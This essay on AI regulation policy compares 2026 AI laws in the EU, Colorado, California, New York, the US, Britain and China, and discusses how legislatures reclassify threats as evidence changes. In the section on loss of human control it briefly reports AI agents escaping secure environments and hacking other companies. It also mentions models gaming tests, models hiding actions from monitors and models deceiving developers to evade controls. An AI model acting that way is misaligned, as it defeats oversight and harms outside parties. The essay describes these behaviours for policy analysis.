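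The same reasoning can support the opposite law. A limit on AI research might, with some tiny probability, prevent the discovery that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. A committee can guard against such arguments by asking how a law would change the chance of disaster and what evidence shows that it would. Statute B must also pass this test, since a claim to halve a risk is as hard to prove as the risk itself. Its 10% chance is at least large enough that new evidence could raise or lower it.

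False alarms are a more ordinary problem. The disaster has a 90% chance of never happening even without Statute B, and a 5% chance of happening despite it. Statute B therefore prevents a disaster only one time in 20, but people bear its costs every time. At a 3% discount rate, it is worth 72 units more than Statute A. If compliance and delayed products cost 100 units more under Statute B, Statute A should come first.

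Caution can even lead to deaths. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and its radiation will eventually kill about 4,000 more. Air pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. A country that rejected nuclear power for fear of catastrophe and burned coal instead could easily have made its people less safe. But much of nuclear power's safety record is due to strict rules, so the comparison is a better argument against banning it than against regulating it.

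A false alarm does less harm when the response to it is temporary. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because a few experts feared that a modified organism might escape and spread. After assessing the danger, they resumed the work under stricter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. According to the same article, nobody can be sure whether the scientists judged the risk correctly or were lucky. Either way, the pause delayed their research only briefly.

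## Turning the order of priority into statutes

A legislature has to turn its priorities into rules that companies can follow and courts can apply. The main AI laws of 2026 rely on criteria such as what people use a system for, how much computing power its training took, or how many people it could hurt at once. None of them classifies threats as "hypothetical" or "present-day", or by when the harm will happen, which is harder to check. In both the EU and the United States, some important rules on present-day harms have come later than rules on more distant threats, or have become weaker.

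### Nine measures compared

The table shows which class of threat each measure mainly addresses. Assigning the classes is a matter of judgement, because some measures fit more than one. A rule on AI-aided cyberattacks, for example, concerns today's criminals as well as future systems.

| Instrument | Class of threat | Wording that draws the line | Duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
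| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Present-day | A list of uses, such as employment and education | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Both | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Present-day | Software that helps make a "consequential decision" | Notice, correction of data, human review | Due to apply from January 2027 |
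| California SB 53 | Mainly hypothetical | "Catastrophic risk" | Publish safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly hypothetical | "Catastrophic risk", defined as in California | Publish safety plans, report incidents, register | Due to apply from January 2027 |
| US executive order, June | Mainly hypothetical | The leading models, before release | None; companies may give the government early access | In use, with details secret |
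| White House accord, September | Both | "Super Intelligence", meaning all AI | Voluntary safety teams and outside auditors | First deadline on 31 December |
| British "Manchester Compact" | Mainly hypothetical | Humans must always keep control of AI | None yet | Planned for 2027, with no bill |
| China's November plan | Both | The whole life cycle of AI systems | Safety standards to come | Announced, with legislation to follow |

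### The EU's two tracks

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has two main tracks. One covers high-risk systems, which the act identifies mostly by their use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. A program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk even if nobody has found that it discriminates. Its supplier must assess its risks, check the training data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the program.

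The other track covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must look for and reduce systemic risks, which the act defines to include both "actual" and "reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers present and future harms, but in practice the emphasis is on severe future ones. A code of practice published in 2025 omits discrimination from the four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

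In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the timetable in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Cooley, the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. For stand-alone systems such as hiring software, the rules will now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys, they will start on 2 August 2028. The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions reported that enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models would still start on 2 August 2026.

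The EU can therefore enforce its rules on models that might help build weapons or escape control 16 months before its rules on biased hiring software apply. People who want present-day harms to come first would choose the opposite order, but EU lawmakers do not seem to have intended a ranking. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that they wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the duties for high-risk systems began. A supplier cannot easily show that its training data are good enough until somebody has specified how to measure this. The number of companies affected probably mattered too, since few train the largest models and many sell or use software for hiring, lending and education.

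The Omnibus also added some protection against present-day harms. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Companies also now have a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

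The high-risk rules are taking much longer than the bans and will not apply to hiring software until more than six years after the Commission proposed them. Both sets of rules concern present-day harms, so the difference in speed must have other causes. A general duty to manage risk needs many more technical standards than a ban on one kind of program. To decide when to start drafting, a legislature should estimate the delay for the kind of law it has in mind.

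Some threats are on neither track. In *Taxonomy to Regulation*, Arda (2024) criticises the EU AI Act for excluding systems designed only for military purposes and for setting too high a bar for systemic risk. Loss of control over military computers, which Gaivoronskaya and colleagues count as a present-day threat, is therefore largely outside the act.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States in 2024. The law would have required companies to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's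 *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The law covers software that companies use to "materially influence" a "consequential decision" about a person. Such decisions concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law applies without proof that the software has harmed anyone or is likely to.

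Suppose a company in Denver uses a program of this kind and rejects a woman's job application. The company must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the program. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain in plain language what part the program played. She can ask it to correct wrong data about her, and she can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

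DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the new law omits the old duty to prevent discrimination. The law also gives the woman no right to sue, because the attorney general enforces it. If she suspects that the program rejected her because of her sex, she would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law, though the explanation might give her useful evidence. Colorado still focuses on a present-day harm but now mostly requires companies to provide information about it.

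### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a page of a public archive of AI laws and policies. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

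- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) contrasts this focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

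California's definition combines several ways of sorting threats. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion measure severity. The risk must also be "foreseeable", which requires more than speculation but not a recorded case. Two exclusions concern causation. A risk does not count if the model only gives out information available elsewhere in much the same form, or if the model was combined with other software and did not materially contribute to the harm. The first exclusion puts into law the idea of marginal risk, which Bommasani and colleagues recommended in 2024.

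The words "single incident" exclude harms that build up over time. Under SB 53, a program that unfairly rejects 100,000 women over five years does not create a catastrophic risk, and neither does the gradual weakening of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes. The practical advantage of the limit is that companies can recognise and report an incident more easily than a slow process with many causes.

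SB 53's main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not directly ban releasing a dangerous model, though a developer could break its own plan by doing so.

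New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The governor signed a revised version in December 2025, and an amendment followed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The amendment, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word but sets higher fines, up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the largest developers, so the office should depend less on the yearly budget than most regulators do.

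In *Winning the Race Against Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Moriarty (2025), a lawyer writing in Colorado's legal magazine, saw the laws of these states as signs of a split among people who worry about AI. He linked Colorado's 2024 law to an "AI Ethics" camp concerned with discrimination today, and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, to an "AI Alignment" camp concerned with threats to civilisation.

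By January 2027, SB 53 will have applied for a year, but Colorado's 2024 duty to prevent discrimination will never have taken effect. One explanation is that lawmakers find it easier to regulate a few rich companies than a whole economy. According to the preamble to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, so the law added fairly little to their work. Colorado's original law would have reached employers, banks, landlords and schools, many of which had never thought of themselves as AI companies.

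### Evidence and the veto of SB 1047

Before he wrote SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener proposed much heavier duties in SB 1047, which California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Under that bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties, be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

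In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. It singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for risky purposes, and he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of how their abilities were developing.

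Newsom then appointed a group of experts to supply that analysis, and they published their final report in June 2025. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53, which a California Legislature analysis called "much narrower than its predecessor", put these recommendations into law.

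The demand for evidence mainly held back duties to prevent harm. California delayed those duties and then passed rules that require companies to produce evidence, which is the order Casper and colleagues recommend when proof is lacking. Legislators also claimed to have better evidence by 2025. The preamble to SB 53 cites the experts' report and the hearings as signs that AI models had become more capable.

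It is hard to know how much that evidence mattered. No AI catastrophe happened between the two bills, and SB 53 required much less of companies. Some of them had lobbied hard against SB 1047, and Newsom might well have signed a bill as light as SB 53 in 2024. The veto therefore only moderately supports the view that lawmakers will act on a hypothetical threat once they have better evidence.

### Promises, principles and plans

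The US federal government relied mostly on voluntary agreements in 2026. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

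As of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. People outside the government therefore cannot check which dangers the government tests for or how much evidence it requires before acting. Developers can read the definition in SB 53 and argue that their models fall outside it, which is harder to do with a secret test.

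On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems far more capable than people. An order issued that day told federal agencies to use the term the same way but did not change the legal definition. Arnold & Porter explains the usage and the order in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Because the term also covers hiring software, it cannot separate present threats from future ones.

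Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before those standards exist. The commitments are voluntary promises to the president, so a company that misses the deadline does not necessarily break the law.

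A British parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). On 30 November he called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes a planned "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency.

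This order makes some sense, since one country cannot control models that companies train elsewhere. It is less convincing for present-day harms. Parliament could give British job applicants a right to an explanation without any other country agreeing, and waiting for the G20 would only delay it.

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Lawmakers who organise rules by life cycle do not have to rank present and future threats, because both can arise at any stage. The agency did not specify which standards will come first, and China's priorities will be clearer from that order than from the plan.

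### What AI laws cover

Critics feared that talk about extinction would let distant threats take over the agenda. Researchers have since used AGORA, the archive that also holds SB 53, to tally the risks that appear in US laws and policies. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. They recorded whether each document mentioned each of 24 risks and whether it set out detailed measures. The table shows ten of these risks.

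| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or reliability | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
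| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Interactions among AI agents | 9 | 1% | 1 |

These figures do not support the claim that future threats dominate. Privacy appears almost five times as often as AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to loss of human control. Lawmakers and officials paid most attention to whether AI systems are secure and reliable. That concern matters for both present and future systems and fits existing kinds of regulation.

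The critics have a better case about discrimination. It appears in fewer documents than dangerous capabilities do, and in fewer than cyberattacks and weapons. Inequality and worse jobs, another present-day concern, appear about as rarely as AI pursuing its own goals. But dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks are partly present-day threats, so even this comparison does not cleanly separate present-day threats from hypothetical ones.

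The counts have several limits:

- They include proposals as well as laws. The MIT AI Risk Repository found that only 43% of the binding documents in AGORA had become law, while 46% were defunct.
- AGORA mostly leaves out general laws. A ban on sex discrimination in hiring applies to software, but it will not appear in the count unless somebody has adapted it to AI. This makes present-day harms look more neglected than they are.
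- An AI model classified the documents after researchers had compared several models with human reviewers on only six of them. The same MIT project warns that AI models tend to find too much coverage in documents that use the language of governance.
- The total covers six years. Somebody would have to compare the documents year by year to test whether attention to extinction after 2023 reduced attention to discrimination.

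Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts about which industries are most vulnerable. The experts gave finance the highest possible rating for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 20% of the documents on fraud and manipulation mention finance. This suggests that a legislature can put a present-day harm on its agenda and still neglect the businesses it damages most. It does not prove that banks lack regulation, because many other rules apply to them.

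An older study, *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Mina Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025), examined only measures that Congress had passed, 147 in all from January 2020 to March 2025. Many were sections of longer acts, and most came from the annual laws that authorise military spending. Congress mainly ordered studies, supported research and training, and brought experts together, but seldom set requirements for AI systems. About twice as many enactments addressed risks, meaning features such as bias or poor security, as addressed actual harms.

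There is disagreement over which threats Congress put first in this period, but it passed fairly little binding law on them and had not adopted strict rules for either hiring software or superintelligence. The states went further. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, most of their AI laws and bills concern bias, discrimination or decisions about consumers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are exceptions.

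Modest federal measures could also take a long time to pass. Hung and colleagues found that one, which created a research fellowship on floods and mentioned AI only as a possible topic, took 664 days from proposal to enactment. Another, which provides AI training for federal employees who buy technology, took 445 days. There was little obvious reason to oppose either bill, so their timetables reflect the ordinary slowness of Congress more than any dispute about AI.

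### Duties that serve both horizons

Incident reporting, outside audits and whistleblower protection are the usual examples of duties that help with both present-day and hypothetical threats. Whether they do depends on how a statute defines them.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, while the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Under both laws, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents.

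Three of the four kinds of reportable incident in these laws involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Reporting this deception gives officials a chance to notice a loss of control before it hurts anyone.

Neither law requires a company to report a discovery that its hiring program has unfairly rejected thousands of women. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but it will have little effect on hiring software until the high-risk rules apply. A drafter who wants one reporting duty to cover both present-day and hypothetical threats could combine the EU's protection of rights with California's rule on deceptive models.

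Requirements for outside audits have been harder to pass. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. New York also dropped an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors about three years sooner than the California draft would have required. If auditors are still scarce, some of the first audits may be superficial.

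The same auditor also cannot easily do both kinds of work. Someone who checks whether a model could help build a biological weapon needs to know biology and work under tight security. Someone who checks a hiring program needs employment records and statistics. A single statute can still give both auditors the same right to see company documents and the same protection from company pressure.

SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. This protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds that a product discriminates has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations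 of the law. That may be enough, because discrimination is already illegal. A future danger may not violate any law yet, so the people who discover it need a special rule more. New York's final act has no whistleblower protection of its own.

### Cooperation between the two camps

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge proposed this kind of cooperation in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), before most AI laws existed. They called the division between the two camps a mistake and wanted more attention to the connections between their concerns, since the methods and institutions developed for current AI can affect how well people manage later systems.

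In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested how the camps could cooperate without settling their dispute. They adopted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy but not on the reasons for it. For example, one legislator may support incident reporting to expose bias, and another to detect early signs of losing control of AI.

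The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin go further in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), arguing that each kind of risk makes the other easier to regulate. They say that lawmakers can amend an early law on present harms when new threats appear, which is easier than starting again. They add that fear of catastrophe can attract money and the support of people who had not cared about privacy or discrimination. They give the example of red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave and can uncover both abusive answers and dangerous knowledge.

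Events in 2026 fit only part of this argument. SB 53 and the RAISE Act show that lawmakers can pass transparency rules for advanced AI, but concern about catastrophe did not preserve Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination or keep the EU's high-risk rules on schedule. There is no evidence that this concern caused either setback; Colorado's law faced a court challenge, and the EU lacked technical standards. Still, a law on one kind of threat does not guarantee progress on the other.

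Moriarty proposes interpretability, the study of how a model gets from its input to its output, as common ground. This research could reveal both why a program rejects women and whether a model has goals its makers did not intend. That is a good reason to fund it, but interpretability is less useful as a legal duty while models remain opaque even to their makers.

Cooperation also fails when a measure helps with one danger and worsens the other, as limits on publishing AI models might. Even a law that both camps support can cause trouble once officials have to apply it. Suppose such a law creates an office with ten investigators. In its first month, a hospital reports that its software gives Black patients too low a priority, and a developer reports that a model hid its actions from the staff who monitor it. The legislators never agreed on the office's main purpose, so its director has no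 guidance on which report to investigate first. They could have reserved a share of the staff for each kind of report, but then they would have had to settle the dispute about priorities that they had avoided.

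## Sorting again when the evidence changes

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as particular risks of the most advanced AI. A legislature sorting threats that month would probably have classed most of these risks as hypothetical. By December 2026 the evidence on all three had changed, more for some than for others.

### AI-aided attacks on software

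In 2023 language models could write simple malicious code, but finding a serious new flaw in widely used software still took a skilled person. This was largely true as late as 2025, when the security company Forescout tested 50 AI models and found that 55% failed at basic vulnerability research (finding weaknesses an attacker could use).

By July 2026 that had changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reported that researchers using an off-the-shelf model took about ten hours to break into WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. One of them thought nobody could have done it that quickly without AI. Ullrich (2026) reported in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* that attackers began using the flaws shortly after the announcement.

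Two flaws emerged in October in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. An attacker could use them to run commands on somebody else's server. A researcher at the security firm Calif had reported them in August, and OpenAI and two other companies found the same flaws in their own audits. OpenAI called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026).

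The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released fixes on 21 October, a day early because details had leaked. Officials feared that attackers would break into servers faster than owners could install the fixes. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services.

Far less harm followed than people had feared. The figures in the table come from Constantin (2026), *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*; SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*; and Greig (2026), *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*.

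| Measure | Number | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the network of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Millions | 22 October |
| Attempts recorded by a research laboratory in Delft | More than 50,000 | 26 October |
| Successful attacks on one researcher's decoy servers | 35 | 26 October |
| Successful attacks seen by the security firm GreyNoise | At least 6 | 29 October |
| Firewalls compromised in one suspected Chinese campaign | 24 | 29 October |

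On 22 October, anyone counting attempted break-ins could report an emergency, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials were counting successful ones and had seen none. The 35 successful attacks on decoy servers prove that the flaws were usable, but the researcher had deliberately made those servers easy to attack.

The firewall campaign is the most serious case on record. The security firm Dream reported that the attackers found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, cut the list to 240 targets and concentrated on servers that seemed to belong to a body affiliated with the US government. Dream also found traces of AI tools, including Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This is one company's account, and the US cyber agency, CISA, declined to comment.

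AI-aided attacks on software are a present-day threat because existing models find serious flaws and attackers work with AI tools. No one has yet proved that the attackers would have failed without AI. A single flaw that lets criminals into thousands of organisations at once should be listed separately, because nobody had reported this happening with PHP by the end of October.

### Help with biological weapons

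In July 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. That period has passed without a known attack of this kind, but this is weak evidence about what the models can do, because few people want to commit one and companies have added safeguards.

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). Language models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory work, but such tests do not measure manual skill or whether a beginner knows what to ask. In the summer of 2025, the researchers therefore brought 153 novices into a real laboratory to attempt tasks relevant to work with viruses. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned participants to use either AI models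 or only ordinary internet resources.

About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

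AI may still help, though a committee could misread this result as proof that it does not. When so few people finish, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the completion rate less than a third of the time. The models also date from mid-2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones.

Anthropic's own judgements in 2026 were more cautious. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

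The trial's results and the threshold are compatible. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved in hands-on work, whereas a company may apply safeguards because it cannot rule out that its model would help. Judged by what existing technology can do, help with known weapons is probably a present-day threat, though no attack is on record. Help with new weapons is still hypothetical.

### Loss of human control

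Many critics of the 2023 extinction statement thought that AI could escape human control only after some unpredictable scientific advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, partly supports them. According to Computer Weekly, it concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a loss of control would require systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, among other abilities.

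Bengio and colleagues had already found worrying laboratory evidence that models increasingly exploited loopholes in the tests meant to measure them. But these exploits hurt nobody outside the laboratory. They show that a model can behave in a way its developers did not want, and perhaps how often it does so under those conditions.

Five months later, in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic caused actual harm. They got onto the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated with each other before attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, also reported that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

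These break-ins were much smaller than the disaster the extinction statement warned of, which is still hypothetical. But a narrower threat, in which AI agents break out of their developer's limits and harm outsiders, now has victims and belongs in the present-day class.

When new evidence appears, it may therefore be better to split an item than to move all of it. Moving all of "loss of control" to the present-day class because of July's break-ins would exaggerate what happened, but leaving all of it among the hypothetical threats would ignore the incident at Hugging Face.

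### Moving too late and moving on weak evidence

One of the PHP flaws is a clear case of moving too late. An outside audit raised it in 2024, but the Foundation's security team did nothing effective about it for two years. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the team was slow because every fix threatened to break other people's software, decisions were made by consensus, and nobody knew how to turn the flaw into an attack. Work on a fix "repeatedly" stalled and restarted. Then researchers used AI tools to build a working attack.

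A legislature can make the same mistake. One sign is that it always justifies waiting by saying there is no known route to harm, although nobody is looking for one. Another is that members keep treating similar near misses as unrelated accidents. A third is that nothing can happen until the people who would pay for a change agree to it.

The opposite mistake occurred within days of the fixes. On 23 October Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws. Two days later it withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. If a parliament had passed an emergency rule on 24 October because of that attack, it would have lost its main evidence the next day.

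Evidence is probably too weak to move a threat to another category if all the reports trace back to one company, if they count attempts instead of harm, or if the only successes came in conditions that favoured the attacker. If a respected team retracts a claim, a committee should check what else relied on it.

It is often hard to tell afterwards which mistake a government made. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) thought that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted", which suggests the precautions worked.

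Many servers never got the fix. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might not receive one. If quick repairs were the main reason for the calm, attackers should have done much more damage to the unpatched servers. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, found the flaws "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit", which probably explains much of the calm so far. The firm Trail of Bits has built, but not published, an attack that reportedly works on ordinary servers.

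A committee can reduce false alarms by requiring a second, independent check. Suppose it receives 200 warnings, ten of which reflect a real change. If one check recognises 90% of the real changes and wrongly accepts 10% of the other warnings, the committee will act on nine real changes and 19 false alarms. If it requires a second check of the same quality, it will act on about eight real changes and two false alarms.

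The second check avoids 17 false alarms but misses about one more real change. That is worthwhile for most threats, but perhaps not for one that could kill millions. The calculation also assumes that the two checks fail independently, so it would not apply to ten news articles about one company's blog post.

### Five triggers and how they fail

A review trigger is an event or measurement, named in a law, that requires someone to apply or reconsider a rule. Legislatures and companies already use several kinds.

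The simplest way to prompt a new sorting is to fix a review date. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year from 2027. Officials can plan for a fixed date, and a minister cannot quietly skip the review. But the evidence can change between reviews. A committee that had reviewed its list in June 2026 would not have looked again until after the July break-ins and the PHP flaws. A review also achieves little if the legislature ignores its recommendations.

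An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep the law must find a majority for it again. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks, had such a clause. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget, and Congress revived it about six weeks later. The threat had not shrunk in the meantime. Expiry clauses can also fail when renewal becomes routine. Congress extended the surveillance law at issue in *Clapper* in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

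Capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's two for weapons, depend on what an AI model can do. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models improve, according to Bengio and colleagues. The US government has also responded to model capabilities. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it, and released it to the public on 9 July 2026.

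The great advantage of a threshold of this kind is that it can work before anyone is hurt. It fails if the test misses the ability, which is more likely when a model can distinguish a test from real use. A company that writes its own threshold, runs the test and judges the result also has an obvious reason to find that its model is below the threshold.

Computing power is much easier to measure. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose systemic risk, while SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The tenfold difference suggests that neither figure marks a known point where danger begins. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and get much of its ability with far less computing. A threshold would then miss a dangerous small model while still covering large, harmless ones.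 The Commission can change the EU's figure without a new act of parliament, but this helps only if officials notice the problem.

Incident counts rely on harm that has already happened. CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have used, and federal agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline. It added the PHP flaws in the last week of October, after tests with decoy servers had confirmed working attacks, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Two PHP2Shell Flaws Enabling Remote Code Execution* (2026). Most of the attacks in the firewall campaign had taken place on 23 and 24 October, before the listing. On 21 October, CISA had sensibly urged everyone to install the fixes without waiting for a victim.

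A count also depends on the definition of an incident. SB 53's reporting category for loss of control covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. Break-ins like those of July 2026 might therefore not count, although they are probably the best early warning so far.

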